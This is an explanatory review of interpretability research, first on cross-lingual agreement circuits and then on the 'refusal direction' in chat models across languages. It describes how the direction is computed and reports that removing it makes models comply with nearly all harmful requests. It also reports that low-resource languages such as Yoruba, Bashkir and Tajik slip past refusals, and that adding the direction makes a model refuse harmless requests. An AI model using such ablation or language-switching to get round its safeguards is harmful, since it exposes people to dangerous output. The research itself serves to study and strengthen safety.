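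The result is one number for each attention head in the model. If the tokenizer splits *meto* ("I put") into *met* and *o*, the model predicts the ending after *met*, so some head has to copy the grammatical person and number from the pronoun.

Gidi and colleagues measured the movement in two ways. Both start from logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Target-logit recovery is the average rise in the logit of the clean form:

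$$M_{\text{target}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(L^{(i)}_{\text{patched}}[\text{clean form}] - L^{(i)}_{\text{corrupted}}[\text{clean form}]\Big)$$

This also works in Chinese, where both prompts call for the same verb form, because changing the pronoun can still make that form slightly more or less likely.

Minimal-pair recovery compares two competing forms. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the clean form minus the logit of the corrupted form, averaged over the prompts. Then

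$$M_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the contrast between *-o* and *-es* is 4 after *yo* and −2 after *tú*, where a negative value means that *-es* has the higher logit. With one head patched, the contrast after *tú* becomes 1. The recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 0.5, so patching this head alone restores half the difference. A head that raised the logits of both endings by 3 would score 3 on the first measure and 0 on the second, because it would make both endings more likely without changing the contrast between them.

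To compare two languages, Gidi and colleagues correlated the absolute values of the numbers in the two languages' maps, always within the same model, contrast and direction. A head that promotes the right form in Spanish and suppresses it in Turkish therefore counts as a match, and a high correlation means only that the same heads matter in both languages.

### How similar the maps are

Among the languages that mark agreement, the average correlation on the minimal-pair measure was 0.588:

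| Contrast | First form to second | Second to first | Marked in English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I / you | 0.689 | 0.633 | No |
| I / he | 0.605 | 0.639 | Yes |
| we / they | 0.518 | 0.504 | No |
| he / they | 0.536 | 0.563 | Yes |

The average covers 11,622 comparisons with a standard deviation of 0.32, so many pairs of languages were much less similar than the average and many were nearly identical. Similarity was lower and more variable on the target-logit measure. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share circuitry more for choosing between endings than for the general task of predicting a suitable verb form.

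Like a cosine, a correlation of 0.588 is hard to interpret without reference points. Some heads are active in almost any task, which raises the correlation between any two maps. *The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.48 between how often each head of a small BLOOM model was active in two unrelated English tasks. It uses a different measure, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but part of the 0.588 probably has nothing to do with subject-verb agreement.

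The choice of prompts may also account for some of the difference between a Spanish map and a Finnish one, which is a reason not to expect a correlation near 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using samples of sentences with rarer or more common nouns. Two circuits from the same kind of sample differed about as much as circuits from different kinds, yet on average the circuits kept 89.5% to 93.8% of the full model's accuracy. Gidi and colleagues could have estimated the effect of prompt choice by comparing two sets of Spanish verbs with each other.

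The comparison with languages that lack agreement had to use the target-logit measure. In every model family, two inflecting languages were clearly more alike than an inflecting and a non-inflecting one. Neither ancestry nor a shortage of text explains this well. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish don't inflect, but they are Germanic like German and Icelandic, which do. Chinese doesn't inflect either, and it has far more text than Albanian or Latvian, which do. In a separate check on 16 languages, those with higher accuracy were not reliably more similar to the others.

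English moved between the groups, and in all six models its maps were more like those of inflecting languages for the two contrasts it marks than for the two it does not. The difference was largest in Gemma 2 9B and BLOOM. It does not seem to arise because maps for the two marked contrasts are more alike across all languages. Among the inflecting languages, the pairs marked in English and the unmarked pairs both average 0.586 in the table, although those figures come from the other measure.

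Gidi and colleagues take this as evidence that models reuse the shared heads when a language requires the same grammatical operation. That may be right, but noise could produce the same pattern. When *speak* follows both "I" and "you", changing the pronoun barely changes the logit of *speak*, so patching has almost nothing to restore. The resulting map would consist largely of small random effects and would not match the map from any other language, even another non-inflecting one. Maps from two non-inflecting languages did differ from each other, which is consistent with noise. The same heads might still respond to the pronoun in Swedish without affecting the verb.

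The attention patterns only partly answer the question. The 20 most important heads gave 29% of their attention to the pronoun in inflecting languages and 18% in non-inflecting ones. But if the Swedish map is mostly noise, its top 20 heads were partly chosen at random, and random heads would also attend less to the pronoun.

Gidi and colleagues also report that heads that ranked in the top 20 for two languages divided their attention in much the same way in both, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted attention into only three categories (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else) and most of it goes to the last. Even the average profiles of inflecting and non-inflecting languages, which they present as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

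Across the saved checkpoints of a BLOOM model, the similarity between languages tended to grow during training. Instruction tuning, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on this similarity.

### What the filters removed

A verb's two forms may differ only in the last token. This rule keeps *meter* ("to put"), whose forms are split into *met-o* and *met-es*, and removes *conocer* ("to know"), because the tokenizer splits *conozco* into *con-oz-co* and *conoces* into *con-oces*. Without the rule, the two prompts would not line up token by token, and the patching would be hard to interpret. But the rule favors regular verbs with short endings. It tends to exclude irregular verbs whose stem changes and verbs whose endings the tokenizer splits into different numbers of tokens.

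In an agglutinative language, the rule can remove whole contrasts. Turkish verbs have an ending for "I" and one for "you" but none for "he" or "she". If a tokenizer split words at morpheme boundaries, *gid-iyor-um* would be one token longer than *gid-iyor*, and the pair would probably fail the rule. The pair might pass if the tokenizer split the words elsewhere. The Turkish results may therefore depend heavily on the contrast between "I" and "you", or on words with unusual splits.

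The second filter removed wrong answers, which narrowed the sample further because a language needed at least 50 remaining prompts to count in a given model. Irish, Persian, Slovenian, Ukrainian and Welsh fell short in all six models. Irish and Welsh were the only languages on the original list that normally put the verb first. Of the 24 remaining inflecting languages, 20 are Indo-European, and the others are Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish. The list included no African languages, and Yoruba could not have filled that gap because its verbs do not agree with their subjects.

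The fixed template does not test the effect of word order. It puts the pronoun directly before the verb, with no object between them, in all 29 languages, including verb-final ones such as Hindi, Urdu and Turkish. It also always includes the pronoun, which Turkish and Spanish speakers usually omit. The prompts resemble a grammar drill, and Gidi and colleagues warn that the same heads may not handle agreement in ordinary sentences.

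### Shared parts and separate parts

An earlier study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), covers only English and Spanish but goes beyond locating important heads to show what one of them passes on. Its test sentences have other words between the subject and the verb. In Google's Gemma 2B, one attention head in layer 13 writes the subject's number (singular or plural) into the residual stream along a single direction, and a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network reads it. The neuron promotes plural verbs such as *are* when its value is positive and singular verbs such as *is* when its value is negative.

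Ferrando and Costa-jussà found the direction in English and used it to steer the model in Spanish. Adding it turned the predicted verb from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the reverse, while the model's other top predictions hardly changed. The method also worked in a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, but fully reversed the prediction only for plural subjects. Changing Spanish verbs with an English direction is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a correlation between maps. However, Spanish is an easy case. Ferrando and Costa-jussà removed Spanish words that took more than one token, and caution that the direction may not work in more distant languages.

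Chinese is more distant, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with English on two tasks. The first involves no inflection. Given "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier work had found the steps in GPT-2:

- Some heads detect that "Susan" occurs twice.
- Others stop later heads from attending to "Susan".
- A last group copies the remaining name.

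In the small BLOOM model, mostly the same heads performed the same functions in both languages, and the correlation in head activity was 0.72, compared with 0.48 for unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found nearly the same steps in two separately trained models, GPT-2 and a Chinese-only model of the same size. Circuits for two languages can therefore be similar even if no single model was trained on both, perhaps because there are few good ways to do the task.

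The second task requires inflection only in English. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the verb takes a past ending in English but keeps its form in Chinese. In a small Qwen model, attention heads that copy the verb from the first sentence mattered in both languages. Two other heads promoted past-tense forms, and at least one of them was often active in English but rarely in Chinese. These two heads also promoted Chinese verbs with *le*, a particle for completed actions, so the label "past tense" partly fits them in Chinese, even though the model hardly uses them there.

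The last feed-forward layers added the English past-tense ending. When Zhang and colleagues switched these layers off, the share of English prompts on which the model's first choice was the right verb fell from 58% to 18%. In Chinese, the share went from 25% to 24%. The Chinese result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was already wrong on three quarters of the prompts, and the whole test used 62 verbs. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can share most of a circuit between languages and use extra parts for a form that only one of them needs. A refusal has no fixed grammatical form in any language, so it may depend less on such extra parts than a past-tense verb does.

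Brinkmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about features. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and of Aya 23 8B, a model built for 23 languages. Features overlapped between languages about as much in Llama as in Aya, so models don't seem to need a balanced mix of languages to form shared grammatical features.

They then tested how much their grammar classifiers depended on the shared features. Removing every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages lowered the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

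A single feature could often change the tense or number of a translation into English, French, German or Turkish, usually without disturbing other grammatical properties. But Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the strength separately for each concept and language, much as the Assistant Axis needed a different threshold outside English. Some features that strongly affected the classifiers had little effect on what the model wrote. The feature sets for "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6% of their members, compared with 13.9% for an average pair of categories, probably because one ending often marks both. Someone who labeled a shared feature from English examples, where adjectives have no gender, could easily miss that it also represents masculine gender in French.

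### Word order

About 41% of the world's languages use subject-object-verb as their basic order, according to *Generalized Optimal Linear Orders* (2021). This order may make agreement harder to learn. *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages* (2019) trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model, on versions of English with rearranged sentences. The networks learned agreement less well when the verb came last than when it came in the middle. They did best with object-verb-subject order, which only about 1% of languages use. The study measured accuracy and did not look for circuits.

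Few circuit studies vary word order. For example, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) extends the task with two names to Spanish, French and Portuguese, where the sentence has nearly the same order as in English. The Chinese sentences used by Zhang and colleagues differ a little more. One puts the object before the verb ("John the snack gave to"), and the circuit was still almost the same. But that circuit tracks names and does not need the verb's position.

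Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested more directly whether the structure of a language matters. They took pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" and trained a direction $a$ of length 1 so that swapping the activation along it changes *is* to *are*. If $b$ is the activation in one sentence and $s$ the activation in the other, the swap is

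$$b_{\text{new}} = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

and everything perpendicular to $a$ stays as it was. They trained the direction in one language and applied it in another, with 12 languages for agreement and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

Directions transferred between languages much better than chance. Similar grammar predicted better transfer at every position in the sentence, while membership in the same language family predicted it less consistently. In the one model with public training data, directions tended to transfer better, both to and from other languages, for languages closer in structure to the rest (a correlation of 0.59 for agreement). The amount of training text correlated more weakly with transfer (0.23).

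This is some of the best evidence that a language's structure matters more than how little text it has, but it has two weaknesses. Each correlation is based on only 7 to 13 languages, most of them with plenty of text, so an effect of scarce text would have been hard to detect. Languages with similar grammar also tend to share tokens and related words, and Boguraev and colleagues did not have enough data to separate these influences.

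Boguraev and colleagues also did not test word order itself. Farsi is the only verb-final language in their agreement test, and the sentences have no object, so the Farsi words come in the same order as the English ones. Japanese and Korean, also verb-final, appear only in a test of "he" and "she". In a third test, on questions such as "I know what she saw", German and Dutch put the verb at the end of the clause. The researchers could not align these sentences with the others, so they left out the verb position for both languages. As with the token filter, the need for matching prompts kept them from testing what would have been the most interesting difference.

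Two studies from September 2026 did change word order. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) rearranged the wording of math questions and selected those that a model got wrong after the change. It then copied activations from the original question into the model's run on the rearranged one, at the subject, object, verb and other kinds of words, to see whether this restored the right answer. The method could be adapted to agreement, but these questions tested arithmetic.

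*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examined how models choose word order when translating into languages including Japanese and Turkish. To translate "the woman closes the window" into Turkish, a model has to put the word for "window" before the word for "closes". The study ran two translation prompts whose target languages differ in word order and copied activations from one run into the other, layer by layer.

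In one example, Llama 3 8B was about to write *voiture* ("car") in a French phrase meaning "green car", and the copied activations came from a Dutch translation of "red chair". Patching layer 14 made *verte* ("green") the most likely next word, so the model had switched to Dutch word order but was still writing French. Patching layer 17 or later made the word Dutch, and patching layer 19 or later also changed its meaning to "red". Averaged over all language pairs, word order changed at an earlier layer than language in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type.

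The one exception involved verb-final languages. On the sentences that included Japanese and Turkish, word order and language changed at the same layer in Llama 3. In a second model, mGPT, the effect on order alone rounded to zero at two decimal places. Only the third model, Aya Expanse, had a separate stage for word order on these sentences, and patching raised the probability of the word with the new order and the old language by just 0.07. The separation was slightly clearer on 31 sentences about having to do something, for which Turkish again uses a different order. On those, order and language changed one layer apart in both Llama 3 and Aya.

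The study also found one attention head in Llama 3 and one in Aya that respond more to word order than to language. Replacing either head's output with its average from another language had little effect when that language used the same word order, and shifted the prediction slightly when it did not. The main evidence for these heads comes from the order of adjectives and nouns.

When translating, a model determines the order of the words it writes, but for agreement it has to handle the word order of the sentence it is given. In Turkish *Ben kitab-ı oku-du-m* ("I read the book", literally "I book read"), the object comes between the subject and the verb, so the model has to keep track of the subject's person across another noun. None of these studies traced a circuit through a sentence like this.

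## The English refusal direction tested in 14 languages

The usual explanation of refusal largely avoids the word-matching problem that limited the agreement studies. Chat software puts fixed markers around each message, and the model reads the markers that follow the user's request before it starts its reply. These markers are the same tokens whether the request is in Thai or English.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the source of refusals at these markers. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three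 ways yoga benefits physical health, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". All the prompts were in English, so the study did not show whether the same direction controls refusal in other languages.

### From two averages to a direction

Let $H$ be a set of harmful prompts and $S$ a set of harmless ones. For each prompt $t$, let $x(t)$ be the residual stream at one layer and one of the markers after the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

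$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x(t)$$

Because the marker is the same in every prompt, whatever it contributes by itself cancels out.

If an activation had only two numbers instead of several thousand, two harmful prompts might give (5, 4) and (7, 4), with an average of (6, 4), and two harmless prompts might give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 1). The refusal direction is the difference between the averages, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. To find a prompt's position along this direction, we multiply its activation by the direction entry by entry, add the products and divide by 5. For (5, 4), this gives (5×4 + 4×3) / 5 = 6.4. The other harmful prompt is at 8.0, and the harmless ones are at 1.4 and 3.0. If the model refused everything above 4.7, the midpoint between the two averages, it would treat all four prompts correctly. Adding the whole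 direction to the harmless prompt at (1, 1) moves it to (5, 4), where a harmful prompt was. Something similar presumably happened to the question about yoga.

Each combination of layer and marker gives one candidate direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and five markers after the request, so there are up to 160 candidates. Researchers test them on a separate set of prompts and keep one that strongly affects refusal but changes little else.

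To compare candidates quickly, Wang and colleagues used a refusal score based on the first token of the answer. If $P$ is the total probability of the tokens that typically open a refusal, then

$$\text{refusal score} = \log P - \log(1 - P)$$

The score is 0 when a refusal opening is as likely as not, about 2.2 when $P$ is 0.9, and about −1.4 when $P$ is 0.2. Refusals open with different words in different languages, so Wang and colleagues gave each model harmful and harmless prompts in every language and collected the first tokens that were typical of its answers to the harmful ones. The list for English included "I", as in "I cannot", and the one for German included *Ich*. Gemma's list for Japanese included the beginning of an apology.

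For Yoruba, the typical opening was *Mo* in Qwen and *Mi* or *Emi* in Gemma, all first-person pronouns, but in Llama it was "I". This suggests that when Llama refused a Yoruba request, it tended to do so in English. The score is only a rough guide, because a helpful answer can also begin with "I". The main results use WildGuard, which classifies the whole answer.

### Adding the direction in other languages

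Wang and colleagues repeated the extraction with their translated prompts, 128 harmful and 128 harmless per language. Their main tests used directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai. Removing any of these four directions sharply reduced refusal in every language.

They also tested the reverse by adding a direction from English, German or Thai at a single layer while Llama, Qwen and Gemma processed harmful prompts. Compliance fell to nearly zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance rate was 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Thai is unrelated to German and has its own script, so neither grammar nor script seems to matter much to the effect of adding a direction.

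Adding the English direction lowered Gemma's compliance rate in Yoruba from 58% to 28%, which was still higher than in other languages. The same was true of Yoruba with the German and Thai directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to induce or remove refusal in a language that safety training has not reached. But the English direction made Gemma refuse about half of the Yoruba requests it would otherwise have answered, which is a large effect. Gemma could therefore refuse at least those requests, so its failure to refuse them without the added direction came at a step before producing the refusal. However, the refusals may have been in English, because the researchers translated every answer into English before grading it, and the grades don't show which language Gemma used.

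A related test covered six languages other than English and Yoruba. It took harmful prompts that a model had answered and shifted their activations toward the average for prompts that the model had refused in the same language. Llama and Gemma then refused all of them in German, Russian and Thai. In Korean, Llama still complied with 21%, Gemma with 23% and Qwen with 14%. Since the shift made the models refuse most of these Korean prompts, they do not lack the ability to refuse in Korean.

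The low compliance rates after adding the direction may look better than they are, because they cover only harmful prompts, and a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction in English makes a model refuse harmless requests, and the same could easily have happened in the other 13 languages. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can trigger refusals across languages, but not that adding it would make a model safer without making it useless.

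Successful steering is also only limited evidence of what a direction represents. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks depending on its strength, so that vector clearly does not represent one concept. This objection applies less to the refusal direction, because researchers compute it from averages instead of training it to produce an effect, and because adding and removing it have opposite results. Wang and colleagues also scaled it by a factor of at most 1, while the antonym study had to activate features at several times their normal strength. Still, a vector that makes a model refuse in Thai may not be what the model normally uses to decide whether a Thai request is harmful.

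### Parallel directions and poor separation

Llama complied with 29% of the harmful requests in Korean and 2% of those in English, a difference that a shared refusal direction does not by itself explain. Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, but that harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English.

To test the first half of this claim, they compared the refusal direction of one language with the difference between harmful and harmless averages in another, at every layer and marker. The cosine similarity was highest around where they had extracted the first direction, which was near layer 12 in Llama, from layer 15 in Qwen and in layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. They describe the similarity as consistently high but present it as heatmaps, with no single figure for each pair of languages, so "nearly parallel" is hard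 to compare with other results, such as the cosines for the Assistant Axis.

For the second half, they used the Silhouette score, a standard measure of how well two groups are separated. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The prompt's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the result is the average over all prompts. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, around 0 when they overlap and negative when many prompts are closer to the wrong group.

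Two languages can have the same refusal direction and very different separation. This table compares the English example above with an invented language whose prompts have the same two averages but are more spread out:

| | English | Invented language |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | (5, 4), (7, 4) | (2, 1), (10, 7) |
| Harmless prompts | (1, 1), (3, 1) | (−2, −2), (6, 4) |
| Refusal direction | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
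| Positions of harmful prompts | 6.4, 8.0 | 2.2, 12.2 |
| Positions of harmless prompts | 1.4, 3.0 | −2.8, 7.2 |
| Silhouette score | 0.60 | −0.25 |

The cosine between the two directions is exactly 1, but in the invented language, one harmless prompt lies further along the direction (7.2) than one of the harmful prompts (2.2). With the English threshold of 4.7, the model would refuse the harmless prompt and answer the harmful one, and no other threshold would correct both mistakes.

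In the real models, separation was best in English:

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.218 | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.317 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.389 | 0.241 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.306 | 0.288 | 0.283 | 0.276 | 0.230 |

In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the harmless prompts and the harmful prompts they refused, as the explanation predicts.

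The Silhouette scores support this explanation only in Gemma, where Yoruba has both the worst separation and by far the highest compliance rate. In Llama, Yoruba has a better separation score than German, yet Llama complied with far more of the harmful requests in Yoruba. Qwen shows the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the high Yoruba scores and attribute them to harmful prompts that form a compact group while remaining poorly separated from the harmless ones. A compact group does raise the score, but if that is why Yoruba scores high, the score isn't measuring the separation their explanation depends on, and it can't be evidence for the explanation in the other languages either.

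Another possibility is that Llama separates the two kinds of Yoruba prompt reasonably well, but both sit too low along the refusal direction. If we subtract (4, 3) from all four English points in the example, the harmful prompts move to (1, 1) and (3, 1) and the harmless ones to (−3, −2) and (−1, −2). This doesn't change the direction or the Silhouette score, but the harmful prompts are now at 1.4 and 3.0 along the direction, where the harmless English ones were, so a model with a fixed threshold of 4.7 would answer both. The Assistant Axis had this problem, since a floor set on English data was wrong for all 30 other languages.

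Adding the right amount of the refusal direction would restore correct refusals and leave harmless requests alone if a language's prompts are only displaced, but no amount would do so if its harmful and harmless prompts overlap. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to report where harmful and harmless prompts lie along the direction in each language, and how often the model refuses harmless requests as they add more of it. The Silhouette score can't distinguish these cases because it is based on distances in the whole activation space, not on where refusal begins.

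The measurement also comes from the layer where the refusal direction works best. Wang and colleagues describe their analysis as downstream of the step where the model identifies harm. Poor separation at that layer could mean that the model did not recognize the harm, or that it did but the information did not reach that layer.

### How universal is "universal"?

The study's title limits universality to safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model already refuses reliably. The method has a similar limit, because the researchers discarded every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score before extracting a direction. This is reasonable for studying what happens when a model refuses, but it means that the Korean direction came only from Korean prompts the model was already likely to refuse. The parallel directions therefore show that a refusal looks much the same inside the model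 in Korean and English, but they reveal little about the harmful requests that the model answers.

The filter matters most in Yoruba. At the rate in the main test, Llama would have to receive about 750 harmful Yoruba prompts to refuse 128. The prompts that pass the filter are likely to be unusual, perhaps because they contain a borrowed English word or because Google happened to translate them well. If Llama usually refuses Yoruba prompts in English, the filter would also favor prompts that make it switch to English. The direction that Wang and colleagues extracted from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages, though it did somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses Yoruba prompts more often. They attribute the poor transfer to weak safety training in Yoruba, but an unusual sample of prompts could also have contributed.

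Every prompt was translated from English, so differences between languages can't come from differences in topic. But translation also makes the languages look more alike, because machine translations often keep the structure of the original and the prompts include only harms found in the English datasets. The test could not show whether the direction also covers a threat or slur that exists only in Korean.

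Translation quality was uneven as well. In the researchers' back-translation check, Dutch scored 91 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, Thai 82 and Yoruba 72. Averages can hide a few badly mistranslated prompts. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) analyzed 1.9 million answers in ten languages from 61 configurations of commercial models. Overall translation quality had little to do with how much harder a particular prompt was to refuse in a given language, but native speakers confirmed that severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme cases.

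But translation probably does not explain the whole gap. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations with versions adapted to the local culture. Within a language, the two versions produced very similar activations, but both were only weakly related to the activations associated with safety in English. The study reports only a correlation. If this finding is right, the parallel directions that Wang and colleagues found may be specific to languages with plenty of training text, which make up nearly all of their sample.

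Yoruba was the only language in that sample in which the models complied with most harmful requests. With only one such language, we can't tell whether the direction generally works less well where refusals are rare or whether Yoruba or its translations are unusual. Researchers could test this in many other languages. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages on requests that they had handled safely in English, and average failure rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The failures were concentrated in certain language families, though the translations for those families also tended to be poor.

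In Koyejo's analysis, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The analysis also offers some indirect support for Arditi and colleagues, because models that were good at refusing one type of harmful request tended to be good at refusing the others, as they would be if a single mechanism handled them all. But Koyejo inferred this from the models' answers, not their activations, and several mechanisms trained together could produce the same pattern.

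### Using English safety signals in other languages

If a model has a reliable refusal mechanism in English, developers might be able to connect other languages to it without collecting new safety data in each one. Several studies from 2026 try this and have to deal with false refusals, which Wang and colleagues did not measure.

The simplest method is to add the English direction whenever the model runs. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) did this in four Nigerian languages and also tested harmless prompts. Llama 3 8B refused every harmless prompt, but using a single sparse autoencoder feature instead of the direction avoided this. In Mistral and Qwen models, even the ordinary direction caused few false refusals. The false refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the model, and a developer could not assume that a strength that is safe for one model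 is safe for another.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes the model's weights instead. It computes a transformation that maps the activations of harmful requests in low-resource languages onto those that produce safe behavior in high-resource languages such as English. To protect harmless requests, it restricts the change to directions that harmless data does not use. In the invented language above, the harmful prompt at (2, 1) and the harmless one at (6, 4) lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so a change that left the harmless prompt in place could move the harmful one only slightly. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and harmful and harmless prompts may differ more in some of those.

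Developers can also address the problem during safety training. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that rewards a model for representing the same prompt along similar directions in different languages. This could help even if refusal directions are already parallel. A refusal direction is a difference between average prompt vectors, so it stays the same when all the prompts in a language shift together. The added term aligns the vectors for the prompts themselves, which could also correct such a shift.

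These methods assume that a refusal does not depend on the language the model expresses it in. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) tested this by steering a Llama model toward English while it was refusing a Spanish request. The answer switched to English, but the model still refused, with "I cannot provide information". The paper concludes that safety training in a language like English inherently generalizes to other languages, as long as the model can express a refusal in them. This test doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because Llama models already refuse reliably in Spanish. The result does show that the decision to refuse can be separate from the choice of language, which is consistent with the antonym circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it can't explain why that decision so often fails to occur in Yoruba.

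## The refusal direction in low-resource languages

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tests whether Yoruba's weak response to the English refusal direction is typical of low-resource languages. Ivanova repeated the method of Wang and colleagues on the chat model Qwen2.5-14B, using machine translations of the PolyRefuse prompts into Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. All three languages use the Cyrillic alphabet. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is Turkic, and Tajik is a form of Persian.

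Before any change to its activations, the model complied with 24.7% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. The number of speakers doesn't explain these differences, since Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian. The model probably refuses more often in Belarusian because the language is similar to Russian, in which Qwen models refuse fairly reliably.

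Comparing Tajik with Farsi may help separate the effects of language structure from those of scarce training data, because speakers of the two can largely understand each other. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found that the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% of the same harmful requests in Farsi. The two studies used different graders, but the gap between the Tajik and Farsi refusal rates is probably too large for that to explain it. Grammar is also an unlikely explanation, because the two varieties mostly share it. The model tested in Tajik has presumably seen far more Farsi, which is written in Arabic script, than Tajik, which is written in Cyrillic, and little of what it learned from Farsi seems to help with Tajik.

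### Removing each language's direction

Ivanova extracted one direction from each language and removed it while the model answered requests in all four:

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
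| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English direction worked in every language tested, and the Belarusian direction worked in nearly every one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work even in their own languages. Removing the Tajik direction left compliance in Tajik unchanged, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more Bashkir requests.

A raw increase is hard to interpret when compliance is already near 90%, so Ivanova divides it by the largest increase possible:

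$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the compliance rate as a fraction. Removing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir by only about 10 percentage points, from 0.879 to 0.977, but it eliminated about 81% of the refusals there: (0.977 − 0.879) / (1 − 0.879) = 0.81.

Ivanova uses this measure to conclude that the Bashkir and Tajik directions fail to change refusal reliably in any language, which is right for Bashkir but too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction had an effect of 0.63 on Belarusian, larger than the Belarusian direction's effect of 0.56 on Tajik, yet Ivanova counts only the Belarusian direction as one that transfers. The Belarusian direction had an effect of only 0.13 on Bashkir, and the 95% interval for the resulting compliance rate (86.9% to 92.1%) includes the starting value.

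### What −1.30 means

The most striking figure in the study is the effect of the Bashkir direction on Bashkir:

$$\frac{0.722 - 0.879}{1 - 0.879} = \frac{-0.157}{0.121} = -1.30$$

The model refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir requests before the change and about 159 after it. The 90 extra refusals are 1.3 times the original number. The same 16-point change from a baseline of 50% would have given −0.31.

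The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the new compliance rate runs from 68.4% to 76.1%. But its size on this scale is very uncertain because the denominator is small. The effect would be −0.85 with a baseline of 85% and −1.78 with a baseline of 90%, and both baselines are roughly within sampling error for 572 requests.

The scale is also lopsided. Its maximum is 1 in every language, but its minimum is −0.05 in English and −7.3 in Bashkir, so negative effects aren't comparable across languages. Education researchers use the same formula to measure how much students have learned, and *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists the unbounded negative range among the formula's known shortcomings. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes an alternative that divides a fall by the starting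 value instead. For Bashkir, that gives −0.157 / 0.879 = −0.18, a modest change in the wrong direction.

Neither version explains why the model refused more. Removing a direction that has little to do with refusal might have damaged the model's Bashkir, so that the model more often gave confused answers or apologized for not understanding. The grader could have counted some of those answers as refusals.

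### Adding the English direction

Ivanova also added the English direction while the model processed harmful requests. Compliance fell from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Ivanova describes the effect as partial in Bashkir and Tajik and weakest in Tajik, but compliance fell by the same proportion in both, 53%. This is about the same as the drop in Gemma's compliance with Yoruba requests.

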